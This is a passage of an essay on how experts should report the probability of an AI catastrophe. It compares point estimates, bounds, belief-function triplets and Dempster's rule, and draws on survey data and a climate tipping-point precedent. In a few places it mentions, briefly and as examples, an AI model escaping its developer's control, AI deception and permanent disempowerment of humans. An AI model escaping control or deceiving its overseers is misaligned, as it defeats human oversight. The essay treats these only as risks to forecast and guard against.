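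Before looking for a mistake, an assessor should check that the two bounds concern the same event. Carlsmith's deadline is 2070, while the survival stories cover a few thousand years. The bounds can still be compared, because a catastrophe by 2070 is also a catastrophe within a few thousand years. Carlsmith's lower bound therefore applies to the longer period too, and the upper bound from the survival stories applies to the shorter one.

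The definitions are a more serious problem. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, but not a future in which AI systems hold political control and leave people considerable freedom in their personal lives. Carlsmith thinks permanent disempowerment of this kind would very probably be an existential catastrophe. His lower bound can therefore include futures that they classify as survival, and the bounds might cross even if nobody had made a mistake.

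Passing the test is weak evidence. If the true probability were 30%, a range of 5–6% would be badly wrong, but its lower end would still be below its upper end. The two estimates may also rest on the same opinions, because a person who thinks alignment is easy will lower both. In the extreme case, the survival stories are the negations of the catastrophe premises. Carlsmith wrote out a version like this and got a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe, which is 100% minus his 5%. Such estimates can cross only if someone makes an arithmetical error or answers the same question differently the second time.

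### Belief and plausibility

A third method starts from experts' evidence instead of scenarios. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, May 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking experts for more than their "P(doom)", slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The method uses belief functions, which appeared earlier as a special case of lower previsions.

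Imagine a die with three faces that you have seen, one with a star and two blank, and three that you haven't. How likely is a star? Lohn distinguishes three answers:

- **Belief** is 1/6, because only one of the six faces definitely has a star.
- **Plausibility** is 4/6, because only two faces definitely don't.
- **Probability** is 1/3 if you go by the three faces you have seen.

Here belief and plausibility do bound the probability of rolling a star. The die has between one and four stars, so a fair roll shows a star with probability between 17% and 67%.

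For an AI catastrophe, Lohn records an expert's view as a triplet [C, N, I]: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The three numbers add up to 1. Belief is C and plausibility is 1 − N, which is the same as C + I. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn calculates the point probability as

p = C/(C + N),

which leaves ignorance out. This is a choice, not a consequence of the evidence. Someone who thought each unseen face equally likely to be starred or blank would say 5/12 for the die instead of 1/3.

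The brief applies the triplets to a 2024 study by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, in which a group "concerned" about AI put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25. That number could have several meanings:

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | What the expert might mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | The evidence is complete, and the chance is one in four |
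| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | There is hardly any evidence either way |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | There is some evidence for it and none against |

Lohn's formula gives 0.25 for each of the first two triplets. The third applies if the expert said "probability" but meant belief. The formula gives 0.25 whenever N is three times C, so the plausibility can be anything from 25% to almost 100%. An analyst can't recover the expert's range from a point probability without asking at least one more question. Lohn suggests asking how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against.

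The extra answers might change what a disagreement appears to be about. A sceptical group in the same study gave a probability of 0.001, 250 times lower than the concerned group's. Both groups could still have the same belief, because their answers fit the triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned group. They would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. This is a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked either group for its triplet. Lohn thinks the two groups' arguments suggest that their beliefs did differ.

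An analyst can also widen an expert's range by discounting it. If an expert's triplet is [0.2, 0.8, 0] and the analyst considers the expert 30% reliable, Lohn's method multiplies the first two numbers by 0.3 and assigns the remaining 0.7 to ignorance. The resulting triplet, [0.06, 0.24, 0.7], turns a probability of 20% into a range of 6–76%. The width comes from the analyst's judgement of the expert, which needs as much justification as the expert's judgement of AI.

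The question is still hard when experts are asked for evidence. Lohn concedes that belief and plausibility are also "attempts to quantify the unknowable", and that experts have had less practice with them than with probabilities. But judging how reliable a source is may be easier than judging whether its claim is true.

### Combining experts with Dempster's rule

Suppose two experts put the probability of catastrophe at 15% and 20%, and the analyst considers each expert 30% reliable. Discounting their estimates accordingly gives the triplets [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Dempster's rule, which led to a sure loss in the puzzle of the three prisoners, combines them by multiplying each number in one triplet by each number in the other.

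| | B: catastrophe, 0.06 | B: none, 0.24 | B: ignorance, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: catastrophe, 0.045** | 0.0027, catastrophe | 0.0108, conflict | 0.0315, catastrophe |
| **A: none, 0.255** | 0.0153, conflict | 0.0612, none | 0.1785, none |
| **A: ignorance, 0.7** | 0.0420, catastrophe | 0.1680, none | 0.4900, ignorance |

When one expert is ignorant, the cell takes the other's opinion. Adding the cells gives 0.076 for catastrophe, 0.408 for no catastrophe, 0.490 for ignorance and 0.026 for conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 1 − 0.026, which gives a belief in catastrophe of 7.8% and a plausibility of 58%. Yager's rule instead counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives 7.6% and 59%.

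The two rules give nearly the same result here because there is little conflict. Lohn also works through two simpler readings of the experts' 15% and 20%, neither of which discounts for reliability.

| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 32–100% | 32–100% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | 4.2% exactly | 3–32% |

In the second row, Dempster's rule gives a lower figure than either expert did because it treats their opinions as independent pieces of evidence that catastrophe is less likely than not. The effect grows quickly with the number of experts. Ten who each said 20%, with no ignorance, would produce a combined figure of about one in a million, which would be absurd if they had all read the same papers. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn recommends a kind of average called logarithmic pooling, which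 gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7] for the two discounted triplets.

Lohn warns in the brief that belief and plausibility aren't always bounds on a probability, and that combining conflicting evidence can break this interpretation. The 4.2% figure is an example, because if either expert is right, the probability is 15% or 20%, and "at most 4.2%" is false. An assessor who believes one of the two is right, but can't tell which, should report 15–20%.

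The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh made the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. In his example, one doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. Another is 99% certain of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, so the rule discards everything else as conflict and assigns the tumour 100%, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. Lohn cites Zadeh and acknowledges that the rules can lead to paradoxical results.

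Combining the opinions of two optimists about AI could cause the same problem. Suppose one is 99% certain of a technical plateau, the other is 99% certain that powerful AI will exist and be aligned, and both give catastrophe a 1% probability. Dempster's rule then makes catastrophe certain. If they had described the same opinions as 99% certainty of "no catastrophe", the rule would have given catastrophe a probability of 0.01%.

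A defender of the rule can answer that each optimist declared the other's prediction impossible, which few experts would do on reflection. If the analyst considers each optimist 90% reliable, the rule gives a belief in catastrophe of 1% and a plausibility of 6%. This is sensible, but the analyst has to notice the conflict before making this adjustment. Yager's rule gives a range of 0.01–100% for the original opinions, which at least makes the conflict visible.

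### A precedent from climate science

Climate scientists faced a similar lack of data when assessing tipping points, where a small rise in temperature can set off a large change. Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, asked experts directly for lower and upper probabilities. Fifty-two experts took part between October 2005 and April 2006, using an interactive computer questionnaire. Forty-three gave probabilities, and the rest declined.

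The questionnaire defined each event by its end state, so that experts would be judging the same thing. The paper concentrates on five events:

| System | End state | Experts who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic overturning circulation | Permanent end of convection in the Labrador Sea, and at least 80% less deep water flowing over the Greenland–Scotland ridge | 16 |
| Greenland ice sheet | Largely ice-free | 13 |
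| West Antarctic ice sheet | West Antarctica becomes an archipelago | 14 |
| Amazon rainforest | At least half becomes grassland, savannah or seasonal forest | 10 |
| El Niño | Average conditions in the Pacific shift towards those of an El Niño | 10 |

An ice sheet can take many centuries to melt, so the experts judged whether warming up to 2200 would start each change or make it inevitable. They answered separately for low, medium and high warming. They chose which events to comment on and could refuse to give a probability for any of them.

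A third of the ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1, and several came close to expressing complete ignorance. The ranges were still informative, because for warming of more than 4°C most experts put the lower bound for every event above 10%, and for Greenland and the Amazon most put it above 50%.

Kriegler and colleagues calculated that the probability of triggering at least one of the five tipping points is at least 16% if warming reaches 2–4°C above the 2000 level, and at least 56% if it exceeds 4°C. Because these bounds are conditional on the amount of warming, they don't depend on emissions forecasts. They also remain valid if the list of tipping points is incomplete, because further tipping points could only raise the probability. The same is true of a lower bound derived from an incomplete list of arguments for catastrophe.

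Another reason they concentrated on lower probabilities is that asking people about a particular disaster may make it seem more likely to them, and experts who were already worried may have been more willing to take part. An expert who gives a range can express concern with an upper probability above zero and doubt with a lower probability of zero. This partly protects the lower bound from the first bias, but it can't correct for sceptics who never joined the panel. A survey on AI catastrophe would face the same difficulty.

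Kriegler and colleagues combined the experts' ranges by averaging the lower and upper probabilities separately, using only those who rated themselves most expert on each event. They then checked how much the results changed when some experts were given more weight. Unlike Dempster's rule, averaging never produces a range that lies below every expert's. But the averaged lower limit is higher than the most doubtful expert's, so that expert need not accept it. For example, if one expert gives 0–40% and another gives 30–60%, the average is 15–50%, while the range covering both is 0–60%.

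*Aggregation of Experts Opinions and the Assessment of Tipping Points* (Basili and Crudu, 2021) later combined the same answers into more precise figures using the Steiner point, a kind of centre for a set of probabilities. The Steiner point of a single range is its midpoint, so the result does not show whether the range was wide or narrow.

Climate researchers can now also use simulations. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* describes a model of four of the five systems, run with 11,000 combinations of uncertain parameters for each temperature path. The estimated risk is the percentage of runs in which at least one system tips. This calculation needs ranges for the temperature at which each system tips, how long the change takes and how the systems affect one another. No comparable model exists for AI catastrophe, so the lower and upper limits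 on its probability would still have to come from the experts' judgement.

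## Whether AI catastrophe estimates should be reported as bounds

Most people who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe give a single number. Published figures run from about 0.1% to about 50%, but they aren't all estimates of the same thing, so some of the spread isn't disagreement.

### The current estimates

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures. The survey used four variations of the question, which produced medians of 5% in most cases and 10% in one, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending an event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5%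 on a similar question, probably in part because worried people were more likely to attend.

In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records on other questions) tried to persuade each other. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the results shown below. The 2024 study that Lohn analysed, which had "concerned" and "skeptic" groups, also included a question about extinction by 2100.

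The newest expert figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel had 339 members when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues described it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In May and June 2026 it estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. In September the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which several AI models search the web and submit probabilities every week.

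*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave roughly 50% in a TIME essay summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026).

| Who and when | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
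| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | Median 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| "Concerned" group, 2024 | Extinction | 2100 | 25% |
| "Skeptic" group, 2024 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.1% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | More than 10% of people die | 2030; 2050 | 0.3%; 2% |
| AI models (AIRO), 2026 | About a billion deaths | 2030; 2050 | Under 0.5%; under 5% |
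| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Irving, 2026 | Superintelligent AI kills everyone | None given | About 50% |

Some of these rows can't be compared. The researchers' 5% has no deadline and includes disempowerment, so it could be consistent with a much lower probability of extinction by 2100. Hubinger and the LEAP experts do disagree. The experts assigned a 2% probability to LEAP's catastrophe by 2050. Extinction would almost certainly meet LEAP's definition of a catastrophe, so anyone who assigns extinction a probability above 10% by 2036 must assign at least that probability to LEAP's event by 2050.

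One person's estimate can also become attached to different events, and reporting it as a range wouldn't show which event was meant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, an estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him as predicting a 10–25% chance that something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could include disasters that most people survive.

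### Disagreement, imprecision and model uncertainty

A range such as "0.1% to 20%" can describe three quite different situations.

A reported range might describe disagreement among experts. Suppose four experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. Each has a point probability, and the range shows only how far apart they are. Asking more experts could widen the range, and it could narrow without anyone learning anything if, for instance, the experts copied each other.

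A range might describe one person's imprecision. An expert who has read all the arguments might be able to rule out figures below 0.1% and above 20%, but have no grounds for choosing among the figures in between. This is a bounded probability in the sense of the earlier sections, and it has no average.

A range might also describe uncertainty about a parameter in a model. Suppose an analyst's model gives a probability of catastrophe of 0.1%, 1%, 5% or 20%, depending on how hard it is to control advanced AI. If the analyst considers the four cases equally likely, their point probability is (0.1 + 1 + 5 + 20)/4 ≈ 6.5%. The 20% case contributes five percentage points of that, so the most useful research would be on whether that case is realistic. Carlsmith's range from sampling the inputs to his six premises is of this type.

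In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. A minister who reads "experts say 0.25% to 12%" might mistake this range for a bound and think that experts have ruled out 15%, when a quarter of them gave 12% or more. The range also doesn't show whether the experts held firm opinions or were guessing.

Amodei's 10–25% could reflect imprecision in his own belief, or it could be his prediction of the estimate he would reach after more thought. Readers can't tell which from the numbers alone, so anyone who publishes a range should briefly explain where it came from.

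### The case for bounds

Several people who give point probabilities say their numbers aren't precise. Harford reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Irving also said he wasn't claiming precision. Bounds would let them include that doubt in the estimate. Currently, someone who can defend only 1–50% has to say something like "10%, but don't take it too seriously", and people then repeat the 10% without the caveat.

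Like Lohn's triplets, bounds also distinguish between people who give the same number on very different evidence. Lohn adds that replacing point estimates with probability distributions usually imposes a structure that nobody can justify. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who ran the study of concerned and sceptical forecasters, have since recommended giving more weight to alternatives to probability, including Lohn's.

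The argument I find most practical concerns agreement.

The concerned group's 25% and the sceptics' 0.1% contradict each other as point probabilities, but if each group would defend its figure, both can accept "at least 0.1%". With a world population of about 8 billion, a 0.1% chance of extinction means 8 million expected deaths. If both groups also agreed that some precaution would remove a hundredth of the risk, it would save 80,000 lives in expectation on the sceptics' figure and 20 million on the concerned group's. Both might well support it if it were cheap, without resolving a disagreement that has survived months of debate.

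The tournament results can be restated in the same way. About three-quarters of the AI experts gave at least 0.25%, and about three-quarters of the superforecasters gave at most 1%. Each figure is a bound that most of one group would accept. But combining them into "between 0.25% and 1%" would be a mistake, because at least half of the AI experts gave 3% or more.

A bound may also be enough to make a decision. In a comment on Marcus's *p(doom)*, the researcher Aryeh Englander proposes starting with the thresholds at which a decision would change. If a government would do the same thing at every probability between 10% and 90%, and all the plausible estimates are in that range, he would stop the analysis there. Englander leans towards second-order probabilities over bounds, but his procedure works with either.

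### The case for points, and Lewis's proposal

Forecasters can score point estimates against outcomes and compare one estimate with another, but the usual scoring rules don't work for ranges. Being able to compare estimates matters even for events that nobody can score. The LEAP experts' 2% by 2050 is clearly lower than Hubinger's figure, but it would be hard to say whether a panel that gave a range of 0.1–10% was more or less worried than one that gave 0.5–6%.

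Point estimates also settle decisions when a range includes values on both sides of the break-even probability. This is an advantage only if the point estimate reflects some evidence. A minister who can't postpone the choice might still prefer an expert's best guess to their own.

Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, argues that forecasters should give a precise point estimate and express their doubt separately, instead of replacing an uncertain 12% with "10%", "roughly 10%" or "pretty unlikely". Rounding 12% down to 10% introduces an error of a sixth into everything calculated from it. Lewis cites research in which even mediocre forecasters got significantly worse Brier scores when researchers rounded their forecasts into seven bins. Superforecasters also lost accuracy when their forecasts were rounded to the nearest ten percentage points.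 Ordinary forecasters showed no significant loss from that rounding, but Lewis suspects there was a loss too small to detect.

He recommends saying how far an estimate would move rather than rounding it. One of his examples is a 12% chance of famine that he would expect to move by six percentage points after five more hours of work. Another is a 12% estimate with a 95% interval of 0–45% for the median superforecaster's estimate. Forecasters can check such statements by doing the five hours of work or asking the superforecasters.

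This is close to how EFSA reads a range, as a prediction of where the assessors' judgement would settle if they took longer. Lewis adds a best estimate, which makes the statement more useful for people who have one, but also more demanding. A coherent Bayesian's present probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Someone who says 2% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to later reaching 20% or more, since a higher chance would by itself push the average above 2%. Someone who gives only a range of 0.1–20% isn't bound by this limit.

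The proposal has two weaknesses when applied to AI catastrophe. The evidence on rounding comes from forecasts of events that people can score, and it doesn't show that the difference between 2% and 3% means anything for an event like human extinction. More seriously, an estimate can be stable without having much support. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the tournament's report, which found that few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. A superforecaster could truthfully have said "0.38%, and another month of debate would hardly move me". That estimate is resilient on Lewis's measure, but an AI expert at 3% could have said the same, and they can't both have had strong evidence.

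Forecasters can partly fix this by saying what would change their estimate, for example "2%, but 10% if a model escapes its developer's control for a month". Listeners learn more from this than from a prediction about further debate.

### Are the numbers too unreliable in any form?

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who write about the limits of AI, think governments shouldn't use these probabilities at all. They accept forecasting as an academic exercise and as an aid to private decisions, but object to using it for public policy, where officials have to justify costly restrictions to people who may reasonably disagree.

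They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a number to a sceptic:

- **From past cases.** Insurers estimate the risk of car accidents from earlier accidents to similar drivers. AI extinction has no comparable cases, and animal extinctions or the industrial revolution tell us little about whether people will lose control of superhuman AI.
- **From theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, because the physics is well understood. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance.
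- **From judgement.** Without cases or a theory, they call the forecasts "feelings dressed up as numbers".

They argue that a good record on other questions isn't enough to make the forecaster credible on this one, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over. Such a record is also weak evidence of how well someone estimates very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for Brier scores to reliably identify the better one.

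That number is so high partly because their two forecasters predict different events, so differences in luck outweigh the difference in skill. If both predicted the same events, the same reasoning gives about 80,000 forecasts, only about 800 of them for events with a true probability below 1%. A determined research programme could collect that many. But it would still have to assume that people who judge ordinary rare events well also judge AI catastrophe well, and Narayanan and Kapoor's first objection applies to that assumption.

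They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Policymakers may then misread the estimates. Lina Khan, for example, called herself an optimist when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission because her probability of doom was only 15%.

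Switching to bounds wouldn't answer this critique. "At least 1%" excludes every smaller figure, and if nobody can justify an estimate of 2%, it isn't obvious that anybody can justify excluding 0.01%. A range based on guesses is also a guess, though a less specific one. Taken strictly, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument leaves only the vacuous range of 0–100%.

Yet Narayanan and Kapoor use a range in their own advice, which is that governments should adopt policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates" and helpful even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented below the essay that governments should also check whether the policies are good enough if the risk is *high*. The reader also pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor express confidence that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is hard to reconcile with their doubts about everyone else's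 predictions.

They answer the first point in a footnote, arguing that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom. This is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't a finding about the probability. A government that adopted it would restrict AI only if the *lower* bound on the risk was above the break-even point, whereas one that put the burden on developers would permit AI only if the *upper* bound was below it.

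Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that extinction is likely, had earlier answered the general worry about unreliable numbers. He compares AI with synthetic biology, where people take precautions even though nobody can estimate the probability of catastrophe precisely. "Imprecision is not an excuse for inaction," he writes. This is right, but it doesn't determine how much action is justified, which is the main question for expensive policies.

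Both sides may eventually be able to check forecasts of smaller harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median LEAP expert gave a 62% probability that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert also gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting AI milestones and economic effects, and Narayanan is a co-author of Murphy and colleagues' paper introducing LEAP. The panel's record on such questions will show whether its members can predict AI's real-world effects, but not whether they can predict extinction.

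### Would honest bounds be nearly vacuous?

Upper bounds are more vulnerable than lower bounds to flaws in the argument behind them. Suppose a panel derives a range of 1–5% from an argument that it thinks may be worthless, and it can't bound the probability of catastrophe if it is. Following Ord and colleagues, the panel has to allow for any probability from 0 to 100% in that case.

| Chance that the argument is worthless | Resulting range |
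|---|---|
| 0% | 1–5% |
| 5% | 0.95–9.8% |
| 20% | 0.8–24% |
| 50% | 0.5–52.5% |

A 50% chance that the argument is worthless halves the lower limit but multiplies the upper limit by more than ten. Because the subject is so new, many assessors would have to admit serious doubts about their arguments, so "at most 5%" would rarely be justified, though "at least 0.5%" might be.

Even the last row rules out both the view that the risk is one in a million and the view that catastrophe is almost certain, and both views have defenders. But the row depends on the original 1%, and a sceptic who rejects the argument for that figure has no reason to accept half of it.

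Panels can get narrower ranges by asking narrower questions. A shorter deadline helps, because there is less time for things to go wrong. So does fixing the conditions. The LEAP experts gave separate estimates for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and for one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
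|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are medians, not bounds, but they show how much of the uncertainty about catastrophe comes from uncertainty about the pace of AI. A panel could leave forecasting that pace to others and give a range for the probability of catastrophe at each pace, as Kriegler and colleagues did with warming.

Lohn expects that honest answers about AI may include "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" that motivate stronger policies. This is a hazard of reporting upper limits. An upper limit of 52.5% in the table, for example, comes almost entirely from distrust of the argument, and nobody in that panel has found evidence that the risk is above 5%.

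### Which end matters to policy

Whether AI catastrophe estimates should be reported as bounds depends on the cost of the policy they inform. Suppose a measure would halve the risk of a catastrophe with loss L, and costs 0.01% of L. It breaks even if the probability of the catastrophe is 0.02%, so anyone who accepts a lower bound of 0.1% should support it, whatever the upper bound. Monitoring and emergency planning may be measures of this kind.

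If the measure costs 2% of L, it breaks even at a catastrophe probability of 4%. A lower bound of 0.1% is then far too low to justify it, and an opponent needs an upper bound below 4% to rule it out. If the range is 0.1–25%, the bounds can't settle the dispute, so the two sides have to argue about best estimates or how cautious to be.

The decision to take a cheap precaution against an enormous loss therefore depends mostly on the lower bound, which is also easier to defend than the upper bound. The upper bound matters most when someone wants permission to do something dangerous. A company that wants to release a powerful system, for example, has to show that the risk is low, and a lower bound such as "at least 0.1%" can't show that.

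Both uses need a bound on the probability of catastrophe and separate evidence that the measure would reduce it. The examples assumed that the measure would halve the risk. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that AI has no natural baseline for such comparisons. An asteroid's path doesn't depend on what people do until they try to deflect it, but AI companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want that, so it is unclear what "the risk without precautions" would mean.

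### How one-sided statements mislead

Suppose an adviser puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1–10%. The adviser can truthfully tell a minister that it is "at most 10%", which sounds like a reason to relax, or "at least 1%", which sounds like a reason to act. If the minister's break-even probability is 3%, neither bound is enough to decide whether to act, but each encourages a different policy. An adviser with a point probability of 4% could also truthfully make either statement.

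The same thing happens with survey results. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that 38% of respondents in the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at every task. The other 62% gave less than 10%, so campaigners on opposite sides could each quote one of these figures.

One-sided bounds also tend to lose their "at least" or "more than" as people repeat them. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept Hubinger's bound in its headline. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him accurately but later describes his claim as a "one in ten chance" and as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), apparently about the same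 remark, drops "more than" and adds the date in its title.

Dropping "more than" weakens the claim, because Hubinger might have meant 30%, while moving the deadline from 2036 to 2030 strengthens it. If the risk were 10% over ten years and the same every year, the risk by the end of 2030 would be only about 4%. An upper limit would have helped prevent the first mistake, because "10% to 40%" is harder to shorten to "10%", and a stated year would have prevented the second.

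An assessor who can defend only one bound should say so, for example with "at least 1%, and we can't give an upper limit", so that readers don't treat the 1% as an estimate.

### One conclusion in three forms

Suppose a panel advises a minister on the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050, using LEAP's definition. The numbers are invented, apart from the best estimates of 1%, 2% and 5%, which match the LEAP medians. The panel could write:

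> **Point:** The probability is 2%.

> **Range:** The probability is between 0.1% and 15%.

> **Range with a best estimate and conditions**
>
> Our best estimate is 2%, and we can defend figures from 0.1% to 15%. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, our estimate is 5% (0.5–30%). Otherwise it is 1% (0.1–5%). We give rapid progress a probability of 25% (10–40%). These figures assume that current laws and safety practices continue.

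The minister can check that the numbers in the longest version are consistent. The best estimate is 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. The highest possible value, using the upper ends of the ranges, is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%. The lowest, using the lower ends, is 0.1 × 0.5% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.14%, which the panel rounded down.

Suppose the minister is considering three measures: an inexpensive monitoring programme, mandatory outside testing and a long ban on advanced AI. For simplicity, assume that each measure's break-even probability does not depend on whether progress is rapid.

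| Measure | Break-even | Point | Range | Range with estimate and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 0.05% | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| Testing | 0.4% | Adopt | Undecided | Best estimate favours it; the whole range does if progress is rapid |
| Ban | 20% | Reject | Reject | Reject now; undecided if progress is rapid |

The point estimate gives the minister a decision every time, but doesn't show that the case for testing is weaker than the case for monitoring. The bare range does show this, but it doesn't help the minister decide on testing. It also makes the rejection of a ban look final, because 15% is below 20%. The longest version shows that the rejection depends on the pace of AI progress, so the minister might reject a ban today and ask the panel to report again if progress speeds up. It also shows that the minister could prepare testing now and introduce it if progress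 speeds up, when the panel's whole range would support it.

The longest version takes a minute to read, the panel must defend all nine extra numbers, and journalists will probably quote only the 2%. A panel that has no best estimate can't use this version. It should give only the range and the conditions, because a midpoint supplied to satisfy the minister would look just like a real judgement. If a panel does have an estimate but withholds it, the minister will have to make one up.

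The minister can't learn from any of the three versions how the catastrophe would happen. Harford describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't ask what kind of machines would supply it. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate and still of little use to a company about to lose its market to laptops and games consoles. Likewise, a minister who knows the risk is 0.1–15% can't tell whether to spend money on securing power grids, controlling access to biological tools or testing AI systems for deception. The panel would have to break its estimate down by route to inform that choice.
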